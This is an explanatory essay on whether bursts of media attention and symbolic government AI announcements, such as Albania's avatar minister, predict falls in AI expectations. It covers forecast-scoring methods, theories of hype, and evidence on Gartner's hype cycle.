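# Do media spikes and political AI announcements predict corrections in expectations?

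## The claim and how to score it

Expectations about a new technology can run far ahead of its use and then fall sharply. Railways in the 1840s, bicycles in the 1890s and the internet in the 1990s each came with a boom in which share prices at least doubled in under three years and then fell by at least half, by the criteria in *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of the financial history *Boom and Bust*. Investors and forecasters would like to know when such a fall is near, and one popular view is that it must be close once a technology is all over the news or institutions start to adopt it for show.

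In one concrete form of the claim, a government names an AI system as a minister, the story spreads worldwide, and observers call it a sign of the top. The first two steps happened in Albania, which unveiled Diella, a digital avatar, on 11 September 2025 and made headlines around the world, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies. The third step is an illustration, but investors have seriously drawn the same inference from magazine covers. In December 2025, Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) reported that Time magazine had picked the people behind AI as its person of the year. Roger Montgomery responded in *The Time Magazine cover curse* with an old piece of market lore that traders call the magazine cover indicator, which holds that by the time an investment theme reaches a cover, everyone who was going to buy has already bought.

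The Albanian example mixes two events. An attention spike is a short, large rise in news coverage, searches or social-media posts about a technology, relative to its own recent level. Symbolic adoption is a public claim to use a technology that changes little in how the organisation works. Deployment, by contrast, means a system is in routine use on real cases, with users, volume and cost that outsiders can check. Diella began as symbolic adoption. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril judged in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was not really part of the government. A test has to count attention spikes and symbolic adoption separately because they often occur separately. A good product can cause an attention spike without symbolic adoption, and many empty announcements go unnoticed.

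A media spike or political announcement is useful as a warning only if it is a leading indicator, one that turns before the thing it should predict. A coincident indicator turns at the same time, and a lagging one turns afterwards. Gartner's hype cycle, a curve on which a technology's visibility peaks and then sinks into a trough, suggests that attention leads, but press coverage may simply follow success. Arnold, Earl and North (2007), in *Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators*, collected 20 years of headlines about companies from Business Week, Fortune and Forbes. According to the summary in Crossing Wall Street's *The Magazine Cover Indicator*, positive stories came after good performance and generally marked its end. The covers therefore lagged the rise, but this result doesn't show whether they led a fall, because "superior performance" in the study meant beating an index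 or a similar company, and a company can stop doing that without losing any value.

### Three things that can fall

In markets, a "correction" is a drop in prices. People who predict a correction in AI expectations may be referring to asset prices, forecasts of adoption and revenue, or beliefs about what AI can do, any of which can change without the others.

The third week of November 2026 is a good example. The Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American share index, fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Yet Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) attributes part of the 23 percent fall in Nvidia's shares to a scandal around its chief executive, and links the wider fall to high borrowing costs, with ten-year Treasury yields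 near 5 percent and the Federal Reserve still raising rates. Nvidia's business grew while its shares fell, but reported revenue is not a forecast, so this does not prove that revenue forecasts held up.

Higher interest rates alone can lower a share's price, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year forever. If they demand a return of 5 percent, they will pay 10/0.05 = $200 for it. If they come to demand 6 percent, they will pay 10/0.06, or about $167. The price has dropped by 17 percent without any change in investors' revenue forecasts or their opinions about the technology.

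Revenue forecasts can also diverge from beliefs about capability. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble* treats the rate of adoption and the price of AI products as separate things to watch. Suppose AI models improve, twice as many people use them, and competition cuts the price per use by three quarters. Revenue halves even though adoption and beliefs about capability have both risen. Someone who predicted "a correction" and someone who predicted the opposite could then both claim to be right.

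### What a testable version needs

Economists who try to forecast currency crises have faced the same difficulty, and their method carries over fairly well. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system that follows several economic indicators. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a crisis may come within 24 months. To put the claim about AI in this form, a forecaster has to decide in advance on the signal, the time window, the size of fall that counts, and the list of cases.

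The signal needs a definition that anyone could apply on the day, such as "AI stories in these ten newspapers exceed twice their average for the previous twelve months". "The peak of attention" doesn't qualify, because a peak can be identified only after attention has dropped. Fortune (2025) described a dashboard by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar that uses zones set in advance for measures such as revenue momentum and economic strain. In November 2025 those two measures were still in the green zone, though worsening.

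Without such a definition, anyone looking back from the share-price fall of November 2026 can choose a warning sign after the fact: the Albanian minister, the Time cover, or Anthropic's record share sale, which took place one day before Morningstar published *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). A long boom produces so many odd events that some will always occur just before it ends. *Are Currency Crises Predictable* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes the same problem in research on currency crises. With few crises and many candidate variables, a researcher who keeps searching will find something that "explains" the past by luck. To guard against this, the paper tests models on crises that happened after the models were designed.

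A forecast needs a deadline, because without one it cannot fail. Believers in the cover indicator count BusinessWeek's August 1979 cover, "The Death of Equities", among its great successes because a long rise in share prices followed. But that rise began three years later, so the cover was a false alarm under a 24-month window. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, acknowledges that the choice of 24 months is "somewhat arbitrary". The deadline also determines whether repeated warnings count as one success or a run of false alarms. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, welcomed the November fall after arguing many times that the sooner the AI bubble burst the better, and added that a year earlier would have been better still.

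The size of the fall that counts as a correction matters just as much. Market commentators usually mean that an index is 10 percent below its recent high, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq had entered a correction in that sense by 6 November 2026. *The Bubble Triangle* sets the threshold at a fall of at least 50 percent within three years. A 10 percent threshold yields so many corrections that almost any warning looks good, while the 50 percent threshold yields few. Even a modest change in the threshold alters the count. Kaminsky and colleagues counted a currency crisis when an index of pressure on the currency exceeded its average by three standard deviations, and Edison found more crises after lowering this to two and a half. Forecasts and beliefs need their own thresholds, such as a cut of a quarter in analysts' median revenue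 forecast, or a set drop in the share of experts who expect a given capability by a given year.

Most popular versions of the claim go wrong in their choice of cases. Advisor Perspectives' *The Magazine Cover Jinx* (2024) lists "The Death of Equities", The Economist's "Drowning in Oil" just as oil bottomed in 1999, Jeff Bezos on the cover of Time shortly before the dot-com crash, and Vladimir Putin before a collapse in the oil price. People remember all of these covers because the jinx came true, or nearly did. Capital Group's *How to spot an AI bubble* compares AI companies' television advertising with that of dot-com start-ups in 2000 and cryptocurrency firms in 2022, both of which crashed soon afterwards. The comparison also needs to include industries that advertised heavily on television and then did well.

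Serious historical lists can have the same gap. *The Bubble Triangle* catalogues twelve bubbles, and includes only those that ended in a crash. A reader can use it to count how many crashes followed a burst of publicity, but not how many bursts of publicity passed without a crash. Edison acknowledges a mild form of this selection bias in the currency studies, which usually included a country only if it had had at least one crisis. Edison expected the effect to be small in a large and varied sample, but lists of technology booms are short. The stories about bubbles also need checking, because *The Bubble Triangle* traces several famous ones to satire or propaganda that later writers repeated as fact.

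A count is better evidence than a list of anecdotes, but it can still mislead. According to 13radar, a markets website, Brent Donnelly of Spectra Markets reviewed the Time covers featuring investable industries or their leaders and found that only 13 percent of the subjects beat the market over the next year. Andy Grove of Intel was the only one that did, so the sample must have been about eight covers. Trailing the market is also a much weaker outcome than a correction.

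### The scoring table

Once the four choices are made, every case (for example, one technology in one year) falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for 100 invented cases.

| | Correction within the window | No correction within the window |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A = 10 | B = 20 |
| **No signal** | C = 10 | D = 60 |

Kaminsky and colleagues judged their indicators from a table of this kind, and Edison gives the plainest account of the measures that come out of it:

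- The hit rate, A/(A+C), is the share of corrections that had a signal before them. Here it is 10/20, or 50 percent.
- The false-alarm rate, B/(B+D), is the share of quiet cases in which the signal went off anyway: 20/80, or 25 percent.
- The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, here 0.5. At 1 the signal is worthless, because it is as common before quiet as before trouble.
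- Precision, A/(A+B), is the share of signals that a correction followed: 10/30, or 33 percent.

Precision means little without the base rate, (A+C)/N, where N is the number of all cases. The base rate is how often corrections happen whether or not there is a signal, and here it is 20 percent. No correction follows the invented signal two times in three, but the signal still carries information, because the chance of a correction is 33 percent when it is present and 14 percent (10/70) when it is absent.

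Both statements are true because quiet cases are so much more common than corrections. The signal goes off in only a quarter of them, but a quarter of 80 is twice as many as half of 20. In terms of odds, the odds of a correction after a signal equal the odds beforehand divided by the noise-to-signal ratio:

A/B = [(A+C)/(B+D)] ÷ (noise-to-signal ratio)

With the invented numbers, 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, or one correct alarm for every two false alarms. The signal would be right more often than wrong only if its noise-to-signal ratio were below 0.25. If only 5 percent of cases were corrections, a signal with a ratio of 0.5 would be right less than one time in ten.

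The share of all cases called correctly, (A+D)/N, is a poor summary. In the example it is 70 percent, but a forecaster who never warned of anything would score 80 percent.

Real warning systems have done about as well as this invented one, or worse. Berg and Pattillo asked how the method of Kaminsky and colleagues would have served someone who used it before the Asian crisis of 1997. They took a version that combines the indicators into one probability of crisis, and counted an alarm whenever that probability passed 25 percent. Over 460 monthly observations from several countries they found A = 31, B = 52, C = 91 and D = 286. The hit rate was 25 percent and precision 37 percent, against a base rate of 27 percent. That beat guesswork, and the difference was statistically significant, but the system missed most crises and most of its alarms were false. (The 63 percent of alarms that were false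 is B/(A+B). The false-alarm rate as defined above was only 15 percent, and the two are easy to confuse.)

A signal that hardly ever goes off can still have a very good (low) noise-to-signal ratio, so anyone who reports the ratio should give the hit rate too. When Berg and Pattillo raised the cutoff to 50 percent, five of six alarms were right and the ratio fell to about 0.07, but the system gave no alarm before 117 of the 122 crisis observations.

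Counting by the month can also exaggerate an indicator's success. With a 24-month window, each crisis supplies 24 observations, so one long warning before a single crash can look like 24 successes. In Edison's study, for example, currency overvaluation ranked first among indicators by noise-to-signal ratio but only fifteenth by the share of crises it signalled at all. Because there have been few technology booms, it is safer to count each boom only once.

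Finally, the signal has to arrive before the peak. Suppose prices peak in March, newspapers fill with stories about the technology in May, and the fall reaches the chosen threshold in July. The correction should be dated to March, which puts the case in cell C, as a correction without a signal. Dating it to July would make the May spike look like a warning two months ahead, even though anyone who acted on it sold after the peak and the newspapers may well have been writing about the falling prices. The window starts at the signal, and nobody can enter a false alarm in cell B until it closes. For a signal in September 2025, such as the naming of Albania's minister, a 24-month window stays open until September 2027. Counting early successes while leaving out undecided cases would inflate precision.

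## Theories of why attention might peak before expectations fall

A warning sign that has worked only a few times may have worked by luck, so it helps to ask whether there is any reason it should work. Research in finance, sociology and political science suggests five reasons why a surge of attention or a run of showy announcements might come shortly before expectations fall. These reasons imply different orders of events, and under some of them the attention comes too late to serve as a warning.

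### Investors who follow the news

The oldest explanation is price-to-price feedback. *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance* (Shiller, 2003) describes how it works. When prices rise, some investors make money. Their success attracts public attention, and stories about a "new era" spread to justify the rise. More people buy, which pushes prices up again. Eventually, prices are high only because buyers expect them to go higher. Prices then fall when too few new buyers arrive, even without bad news about the technology. Shiller's evidence includes Ponzi schemes, in which a fraudster pays early investors with later investors' money. In Albania in 1996 and 1997, such schemes had nothing to offer but excitement about returns, yet their liabilities reached half a year's GDP.

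Shiller also gives the feedback as an equation:

p = θ + [c/(1 − c)] × (θ − φ)

Here p is the price, θ is the effect of everything other than feedback on demand, φ is a weighted average of past values of θ, and c, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the feedback. Suppose c is 0.5 and good news permanently raises θ by $10. The price first jumps by $20 because φ has not yet moved, then falls as φ catches up, leaving a gain of $10. Enthusiasm and price peak together, so in this version attention is a coincident indicator.

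Attention could peak before expectations fall if enthusiasm spreads like a disease. *Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) calls a bubble a kind of social epidemic. Suppose the price depends on how many people have bought so far, and press coverage depends on how many are buying for the first time this month. In a simple epidemic, the number of new buyers peaks when half of the eventual buyers have bought, so coverage would peak while the price was still rising. To predict when the price will peak, however, a forecaster would need to know how many people will eventually buy.

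Attention may also push prices up because it brings in many more buyers than sellers. Nobody can study thousands of shares, so people mostly buy ones they have noticed. When they sell, they only have to look through what they own. *All that Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2006; published in a journal in 2008) tested this idea on several sets of trading records, including those of 78,000 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The median household held shares in fewer than three companies, so most had little to sell. They could have bet against an overpriced company by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, but only 0.29 percent of positions were short.

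Overall, these households made about 1.2 purchases for every sale. The ratio was nearly two in shares with unusually heavy trading and after a day of very poor returns, so bad news attracted buyers as well. Attention influenced professional fund managers least.

Barber and Odean measured only purchases. For the later fall in prices, they cite a study of the Shanghai exchange by Seasholes and Wu, in which individuals rushed to buy shares that had just hit the daily limit on price rises. Prices returned to their earlier level within ten trading days. But another study they cite found that shares with unusually heavy trading tended to rise over the following month. If attention leads a reversal in this way, it does so by days or weeks, while the claim about technology booms concerns months or years. The theory also explains why people pick one share over another, so a rush into one AI company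 could draw money from its rivals and leave the sector's overall value unchanged.

### Organisations that copy, promise and announce

Organisations can join a boom without making much use of the technology. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many formal structures exist because society regards them as rational. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not its work improves. It can then keep the structure separate from what its staff do, which the paper calls decoupling. For example, a ministry might publish an AI strategy while its officials work as before.

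Such imitation should come late, once there is a norm to copy. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes a study of 2,700 American hospitals that adopted total quality management, a method for improving how an organisation works. Early adopters tailored the method to their own problems, while late adopters increasingly copied the standard version.

But a technology can be late in its spread without expectations being about to fall. A norm can last for decades, and an organisation that benefits from an empty programme has no reason to expose it. Forecasts will be too high if analysts have mistaken the imitators for real customers. Suppose 100 firms announce AI programmes and analysts expect each to spend $1 million a year. If 60 of the programmes are for show, annual revenue will be $40 million instead of $100 million, and forecasts will fall, though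 perhaps not until the accounts come out.

The tone of discussion might be a better clue than its volume, but it too looks like a coincident indicator. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management Fashion*, found that discussion of a management fashion was emotional and uncritical during the upswing, and more reasoned and qualified during the downswing.

Unmet promises are a more definite explanation for disappointment. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, study how statements about the future change what people do now. When a firm or laboratory promises a result, the promise attracts money and partners. Others make plans that depend on it, and it becomes an obligation, often with a deadline. If the result does not arrive, the people who relied on it may withdraw. According to Shi and Herniman's review, disappointing projects, competing technologies and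 turmoil in financial markets can all reverse expectations.

In this account, the announcement comes before the fall in expectations, and the promised date gives a rough idea of the lead time. A company that promises driverless taxis within three years may disappoint people in three years, regardless of how much press coverage it gets. The signal to count is a specific promise with a date, because only that kind of promise has a deadline to miss. Shi and Herniman cite an analysis by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. For natural gas and hydrogen, the number of specific or short-term statements rose and fell sharply at first, then settled at a high level several years later.

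Politicians probably take up a subject after both experts and the public. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. Experts worry about a problem long before the public does. A dramatic event then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a solution, people gradually learn what the solution would cost, and interest moves to something else. Governments create programmes while interest is high, and these usually continue after it fades. Downs was writing about problems such as pollution, so applying the cycle to technologies is an analogy. Still, politicians gain most from announcing something voters are already thinking about, which suggests that political announcements lag public attention. Announcements could still come before a correction in expectations, but the theory gives no reason to expect one, because people can lose interest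 in a subject without changing their minds about it.

### A formal model of the overshoot

These accounts do not predict how large a swing in expectations should be or how long it should last. According to *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), the literature only sketches how the hype cycle connects to the S-shaped curve of actual adoption. Shi and Herniman try to connect the two by dividing expectations into emotional and logical ones. Emotional expectations ("this will change everything") spread and fade quickly, while logical expectations ("this will cut our costs by a tenth within two years") build slowly because they need evidence. Emotional expectations dominate at first, and total expectations fall when logical ones begin to replace them. The theory has no equations, and its only test so far is a preliminary set of interviews about the history of impact investing, in which positive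 emotional expectations peaked around 2009 while logical ones rose steadily.

*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018) gives a mathematical model that treats opinions as customers in a queue. Pieces of information about a new technology, called tokens, enter a public pool at an average rate λ. Every token is enthusiastic when it arrives. Experts (only one in the simplest version) read the tokens at a higher average rate, μ, and always take the one that has waited longest. If it has waited less than a time T, the expert returns it to the back of the queue as a fresh, enthusiastic token. If it has waited longer than T, its flaws have had time to emerge and the expert discards it. The number of tokens in the pool, N, represents the collective expectation.

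An example with invented numbers shows how N overshoots. Suppose 10 tokens arrive each month, the expert reads 20 a month, and T is six months. At first the queue is short, so every token goes back into the pool and N grows by 10 a month. After 12 months N reaches 120, or μT. A token that joins now has 120 others ahead of it and will wait six months, long enough to turn sceptical. But the expert is still reading tokens that joined earlier and waited less, so N keeps growing until month 18, when it reaches 180.

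From then on the expert discards 20 tokens a month while only 10 arrive. N is back at 120 by month 24, but the queue is still full of tokens that joined when it was longer, so the expert keeps discarding until month 30, when N reaches its low of 60. Both the overshoot and the slump come from the delay between a token joining the queue and the expert reading it. The drop from peak to trough is Δ = μT, here 120, and would be zero with no delay.

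After the first swing, which takes longer because the pool starts empty, N would rise and fall in a regular cycle. A rise of μT at speed λ takes 12 months, and a fall of μT at speed μ − λ takes another 12. In general the length of a cycle is

H = T × [2 + λ/(μ − λ) + (μ − λ)/λ]

The paper has μ instead of λ in the last denominator. That would make the cycle 21 months long, which does not fit the model's rates of rise and fall.

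The disappointment is an assumption of the model, since tokens can turn from enthusiastic to sceptical but never back, and the quality of the technology has no effect. Hashemi and colleagues did not test the model on data from a real technology. New information arrives at a constant rate in the model, so if press coverage corresponds to that inflow, the amount of coverage stays flat while expectations soar and collapse, and gives no warning of the fall.

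The paper also covers how quickly an investor could detect the turn by watching a noisy measure of expectations. Fewer false alarms mean a later warning. By the paper's formula for the best detector of this type, raising the average time between false alarms from 16 units to 142 doubles the average delay, from about 1.8 units to 3.6. The delay is measured from the turn, so even this detector is a lagging indicator.

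A curve can also have the shape of the hype cycle without any disappointment. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, built one from scientific papers and patents. They assumed that the total number of papers on a subject follows a logistic curve, C = k/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at k. The number of new papers per year is the slope of this curve, so it follows a bell-shaped curve. Patents draw on all the knowledge gathered so far, so the number of patents per year follows the shape of C, some years later.

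If patents lag far enough behind papers, the combined count of both climbs to a peak, dips and recovers to a plateau. In the main example, the organic light-emitting diodes used in many screens, research took off in 1990 and patents in 1995, and the delay was too short to produce a dip. The height of the peak depends partly on how papers are weighted against patents, because the two have no common unit. Even so, a "trough of disillusionment" in document counts may only reflect a shift from research to engineering.

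### Reasons the fall may not come

Announcements can bring in the money needed to keep a promise. OpenAI agreed a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023 and raised up to $40 billion more in April 2025, partly to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Such funding pays for researchers and computers, which gives the company more time to deliver and its suppliers real revenue to report. The funding can postpone a correction, prevent one, or make the eventual fall larger if the promise still fails.

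Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promoters of AGI can keep postponing disappointment. Ordinary hype is short-lived and creates a sense that an opportunity is about to close. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check the promise now. Uncertainty about what AGI is, what it would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money helps to sustain deep hype, as does uncertainty about its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Warnings of extinction help as well, because they hold attention just as hopeful promises do and make the technology seem inevitable. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks venture capital drives deep hype, which concentrates power over technology in private hands.

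If this is right, a burst of attention to AGI may be followed by another burst instead of a fall, and the media spike will have falsely signaled a correction. But the paper is a theoretical reading of selected statements by industry figures. It does not measure attention or investment over time, or systematically compare AGI with nuclear fusion or quantum computing, which it names as similar cases. It treats AGI as technically infeasible, although it cites two researchers who argue that language models already qualify as AGI.

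Some of the promises are also easier to check than the theory implies. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and anyone can score that forecast once the date passes. The paper also puts two events in the wrong order. It places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing, but dates the letter to 22 March 2023 and the hearing to 16 May.

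A reliable signal could also stop leading prices once traders know about it. Shiller's lecture explains that short-term price changes are hard to forecast because, if they were easy, traders could get rich within a year or so. Suppose everyone knows that a $100 share will fall to $80 three months after its industry appears on a magazine cover. Holders will sell on the day of the cover, and the price will drop to about $80 at once, making the cover a coincident signal instead of a leading one. If traders can guess next month's cover, they will sell even sooner, and the cover will become a lagging signal. In Shanghai, a small group of professionals did something similar when prices were rising, and profited by anticipating the rush of individual buyers.

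This argument is weaker over long periods, where Shiller reports that returns are more predictable. A warning that prices will fall within the next five years could remain useful even if everyone knows about it, because an investor who bets on it may lose money for years before prices fall. The argument also does not carry over directly to the other two kinds of correction. Traders cannot prevent a missed revenue target by selling early, and their trades do not determine what an AI system can do.

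Heavy attention may also be an accurate response to progress. When a technology improves quickly, reporters have more to write about, more organisations try it, and investors have good reason to pay more for the companies that make it. Barber and Odean point out that attention can serve people well if the things that attract it also matter to them. A later fall in prices would not prove that the attention was misplaced. Shiller notes that the American stock market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all inflated again within a few years.

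### What each theory predicts

| Mechanism | Predicted timing | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Price feedback | Attention follows rising prices and peaks with them, or earlier if it tracks new buyers | Coverage regularly surges before prices have risen, or prices stay high long after new buyers stop arriving |
| Limited attention | Attention leads a reversal in share prices by days or weeks | Prices keep their gains after attention fades, even where short selling is difficult |
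| Imitation | Symbolic adoption clusters late; revenue forecasts fall later if they counted imitators as customers | Early adopters' programmes are as empty as those of late adopters |
| Promises | Dated promises lead; forecasts or beliefs fall around the deadline | Missed deadlines leave funding and forecasts unchanged |
| Political attention | Announcements lag public attention; the theory does not predict a correction | Governments regularly make announcements before the public takes an interest |
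| Deep hype | Attention stays high or returns, and promoters keep postponing the fall | Attention and investment collapse while the promises are still too vague to fail |

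## How well technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle

Many people who expect expectations to fall after a burst of attention are thinking of the hype cycle, a curve introduced in 1995 by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Gartner has published charts every year since, placing named technologies along the curve. These charts are weaker evidence than a thirty-year record of dated judgements would suggest, mostly because of how Gartner's analysts decide where to place each technology.

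### The five stages

Linden and Fenn (2003) explained the method to Gartner's clients in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. The curve plots a technology's visibility against its maturity. Visibility rises steeply after an initial event, peaks, falls, and then climbs again more slowly. Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise mainly to media speculation, and the second to better products and growing adoption. They give several markers for each stage.

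| Stage | Publicity | Products and money | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts interest | Laboratory prototypes, perhaps some early venture capital | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Mass-media hype begins on the way up; negative press begins as problems emerge | Expensive first products that need customising; start-ups multiply and early backers may want to sell | Almost none |
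| Trough of disillusionment | Media interest wanes, apart from cautionary tales | Vendors merge or fail while the survivors improve their products | Under 5 percent |
| Slope of enlightenment | Attention rises again as real use grows | Second- and third-generation products | Often well under 5 percent at the start, rising towards 30 percent |
| Plateau of productivity | Hype typically disappears once the technology is fully mature | Products that work out of the box | About 30 percent of the target audience at the start, and growing fast |

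The trough combines several kinds of decline. Reporters lose interest, some vendors go bankrupt, and shares in start-ups become cheap after what Linden and Fenn call a "microbubble". These need not happen together, and only the last is a correction in asset prices. Shi and Herniman criticize users of the model for treating the vertical axis sometimes as visibility and sometimes as expectations. If it is visibility, a drop in the curve may mean only that newspapers are covering other subjects.

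The curve also has no fixed timescale. Linden and Fenn say a normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the whole cycle, a fast one two to four years, and a "long-fuse" technology such as e-mail one or two decades. They give no durations for the separate stages. Even if forecasters knew that a technology had peaked this month, they couldn't use the curve alone to set a deadline for the trough, which might come next year or much later.

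Gartner has also changed how it defines the stages. In 2003 it described the peak as a time of almost no adoption and poor products. It now describes the peak as a time when usage is increasing but there is still more hype than proof. A technology with a million satisfied users could fit the newer description but not the older one, so comparing charts from different decades is risky.

### Placing a technology by its hype

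Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by agreeing on its levels of hype and maturity. Linden and Fenn explain that hype counts for more early in the cycle, when little is known about how well the technology works. Maturity matters more later, as evidence about performance and adoption comes in.

The early part of the curve is circular as evidence because analysts use media coverage to place technologies on it. Suppose newspapers write about a technology constantly in one year and much less two years later. The analysts put it at the peak because coverage was heavy, then in the trough because coverage has soured or dried up. The two charts would match the curve perfectly even if the technology's sales had tripled in the meantime. In the scoring table from the first section, the signal and the correction would both come from the same measurement. The charts would confirm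 only that very high attention eventually falls, which is nearly true by definition. A real test has to use a different source for each, for example news counts for the signal and analysts' revenue forecasts for the correction.

The charts also don't give a fixed level of hype that would identify the peak as it happens. Linden and Fenn put each technology on its own scale, because a niche product such as mesh networking will never get as much coverage as video on demand. A technology's position can vary between charts. In 2003, speech recognition was further along the cycle in call centres than on desktop computers.

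The circularity is only partial, because outsiders can check some of Gartner's claims. A technology on the plateau should be widely adopted. Gartner's charts also include estimates of how long each technology will take to reach mainstream use, which can turn out wrong.

The exceptions are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat the curve as a law. Linden and Fenn write that the chart leads people to expect most technologies to go "inevitably" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also describe many that do something else:

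- "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, come into wide use without much fanfare and skip both the peak and the trough.
- "Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment.
- "Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them, and they usually spend a long time in the trough before they become obsolete or return, often inside other products.
- Some technologies go extinct when a competitor overtakes them, and others split, merge or vanish into larger products.

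All of these patterns occur, but together they cover almost every path that attention could follow, including never peaking, peaking many times and collapsing for good. An analyst who chooses the category after seeing the path can therefore make almost any technology fit the model.

Linden and Fenn listed artificial intelligence as a phoenix in 2003, along with "intelligent agents". The model predicts that enthusiasm for a phoenix will give way to disappointment and then return, but it doesn't predict when. That is a fair description of AI's past, but it would be little help to an investor deciding whether to sell.

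Their list of ghosts included video on demand, which streaming services such as Netflix later turned into an everyday product. Other technologies that haven't recovered may only need faster networks or cheaper parts, so any count of permanent failures depends on when it is made.

### What happened to the technologies on the charts

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after finding no earlier retrospective. Icon Ventures wrote on its website that the predictions had held up "not that well." Some entries from the original 1995 chart, such as object-oriented programming, had become so common that people no longer noticed them. Emergent computing had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades longer to mature.

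*Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a computer-networking blog, also summarizes Mullany as concluding that many technologies died and that others made progress when nobody was looking. Mullany also found that major technologies went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. Every count based on the charts leaves out any technology that succeeded without ever appearing on one, which makes hype look like a more normal stage on the way to success than it is.

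The best-known numbers come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. Only "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. The Economist estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not rise again. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general bust. Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet on blockchains), carbon nanotubes and the idea of a 3D printer in every home fell out of favour and had not recovered.

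The article responded to technologists who took the gloom about AI in 2024 as a sign of eventual triumph, because the curve recovers after the trough. Its numbers are good evidence against that inference, but much weaker evidence on whether a peak of attention predicts a fall. Testing that would require knowing how many technologies at the peak went on to the trough, and how many that got little attention also disappointed people.

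A rough calculation suggests that about half of the technologies on the charts enter the trough of disillusionment. If 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and those 20 are also the four in ten that recover from the trough, then 20/0.4 = 50 must have entered it, and 30 never recovered. The Economist did not publish this breakdown, and its two estimates may refer to different sets of technologies. But if the calculation is about right, a forecaster who predicted disillusionment for every technology would be right about half the time. Heavy coverage is useful as a warning only if the technologies that receive it enter the trough more often than that.

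All such numbers are uncertain because technologies disappear from the charts. Gartner (2024) explained that its main chart, the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, condenses more than 2,000 technologies into a short list each year, and the 2024 edition had 25. A technology can drop off because it failed, matured, was absorbed into another technology or was renamed, or because the analysts found something more topical. Suppose 100 technologies enter the trough, and on later charts 40 recover, 20 visibly fail and 40 disappear. The recovery rate is 40 percent if all the missing ones failed, and 80 percent if they all became ordinary products. Narrowing that range requires tracing each missing technology through sales or usage records. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that hype cycles are hard to test because the data are "vibe-based".

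Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the research and looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. They found "incongruences" in Gartner's reports. This counts against the model more than the same result from someone else's data would, because analysts who place technologies partly by hype should find it easy to produce a consistent curve. Dedehayir and Steinert still proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within established models of how technologies develop and spread, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

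Other researchers have counted patents, news stories or searches instead of using Gartner's placements. According to Shi and Herniman's review, most of this work, including a 2012 study by Jun, set out to confirm that hype patterns exist. Alkemade and Suurs, whose analysis of public statements about Dutch biofuels was discussed in the previous section, found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they followed. This is better evidence that attention and expectations can rise and fall together, because it does not depend on a consultant's judgement. However, three technologies in one country are too few to establish a base rate, and a rise and fall in public statements does not show that heavy attention predicted the fall.

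The timing of the peak may also depend on what researchers count. Shi and Herniman cite research in which early adopters relied on technical publications and late adopters followed the mainstream media. If so, engineers could lose enthusiasm for a technology in the same year that newspapers start covering it. A spike in newspaper coverage would then come after specialists' doubts but before the general public's, so whether it is a leading or a lagging indicator could depend on whose expectations a study measures.

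### Gartner's defence

Gartner says the chart helps clients time their decisions and avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late or hanging on too long. Linden and Fenn advise companies against investing in a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignoring it just because it has fallen short of early hopes.

That advice is sensible, and none of the findings above count against it, but following it does not require a curve. If hype is a poor reason to invest and disappointment is a poor reason to stay away, a company can learn little about an investment from the early part of the curve, which mostly records hype. Linden and Fenn partly concede this. They recommend that companies rank technologies using scorecards and other tools that compare the options. They found the hype cycle most useful for explaining to colleagues why the planning department's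 view of a technology differs from the press coverage.

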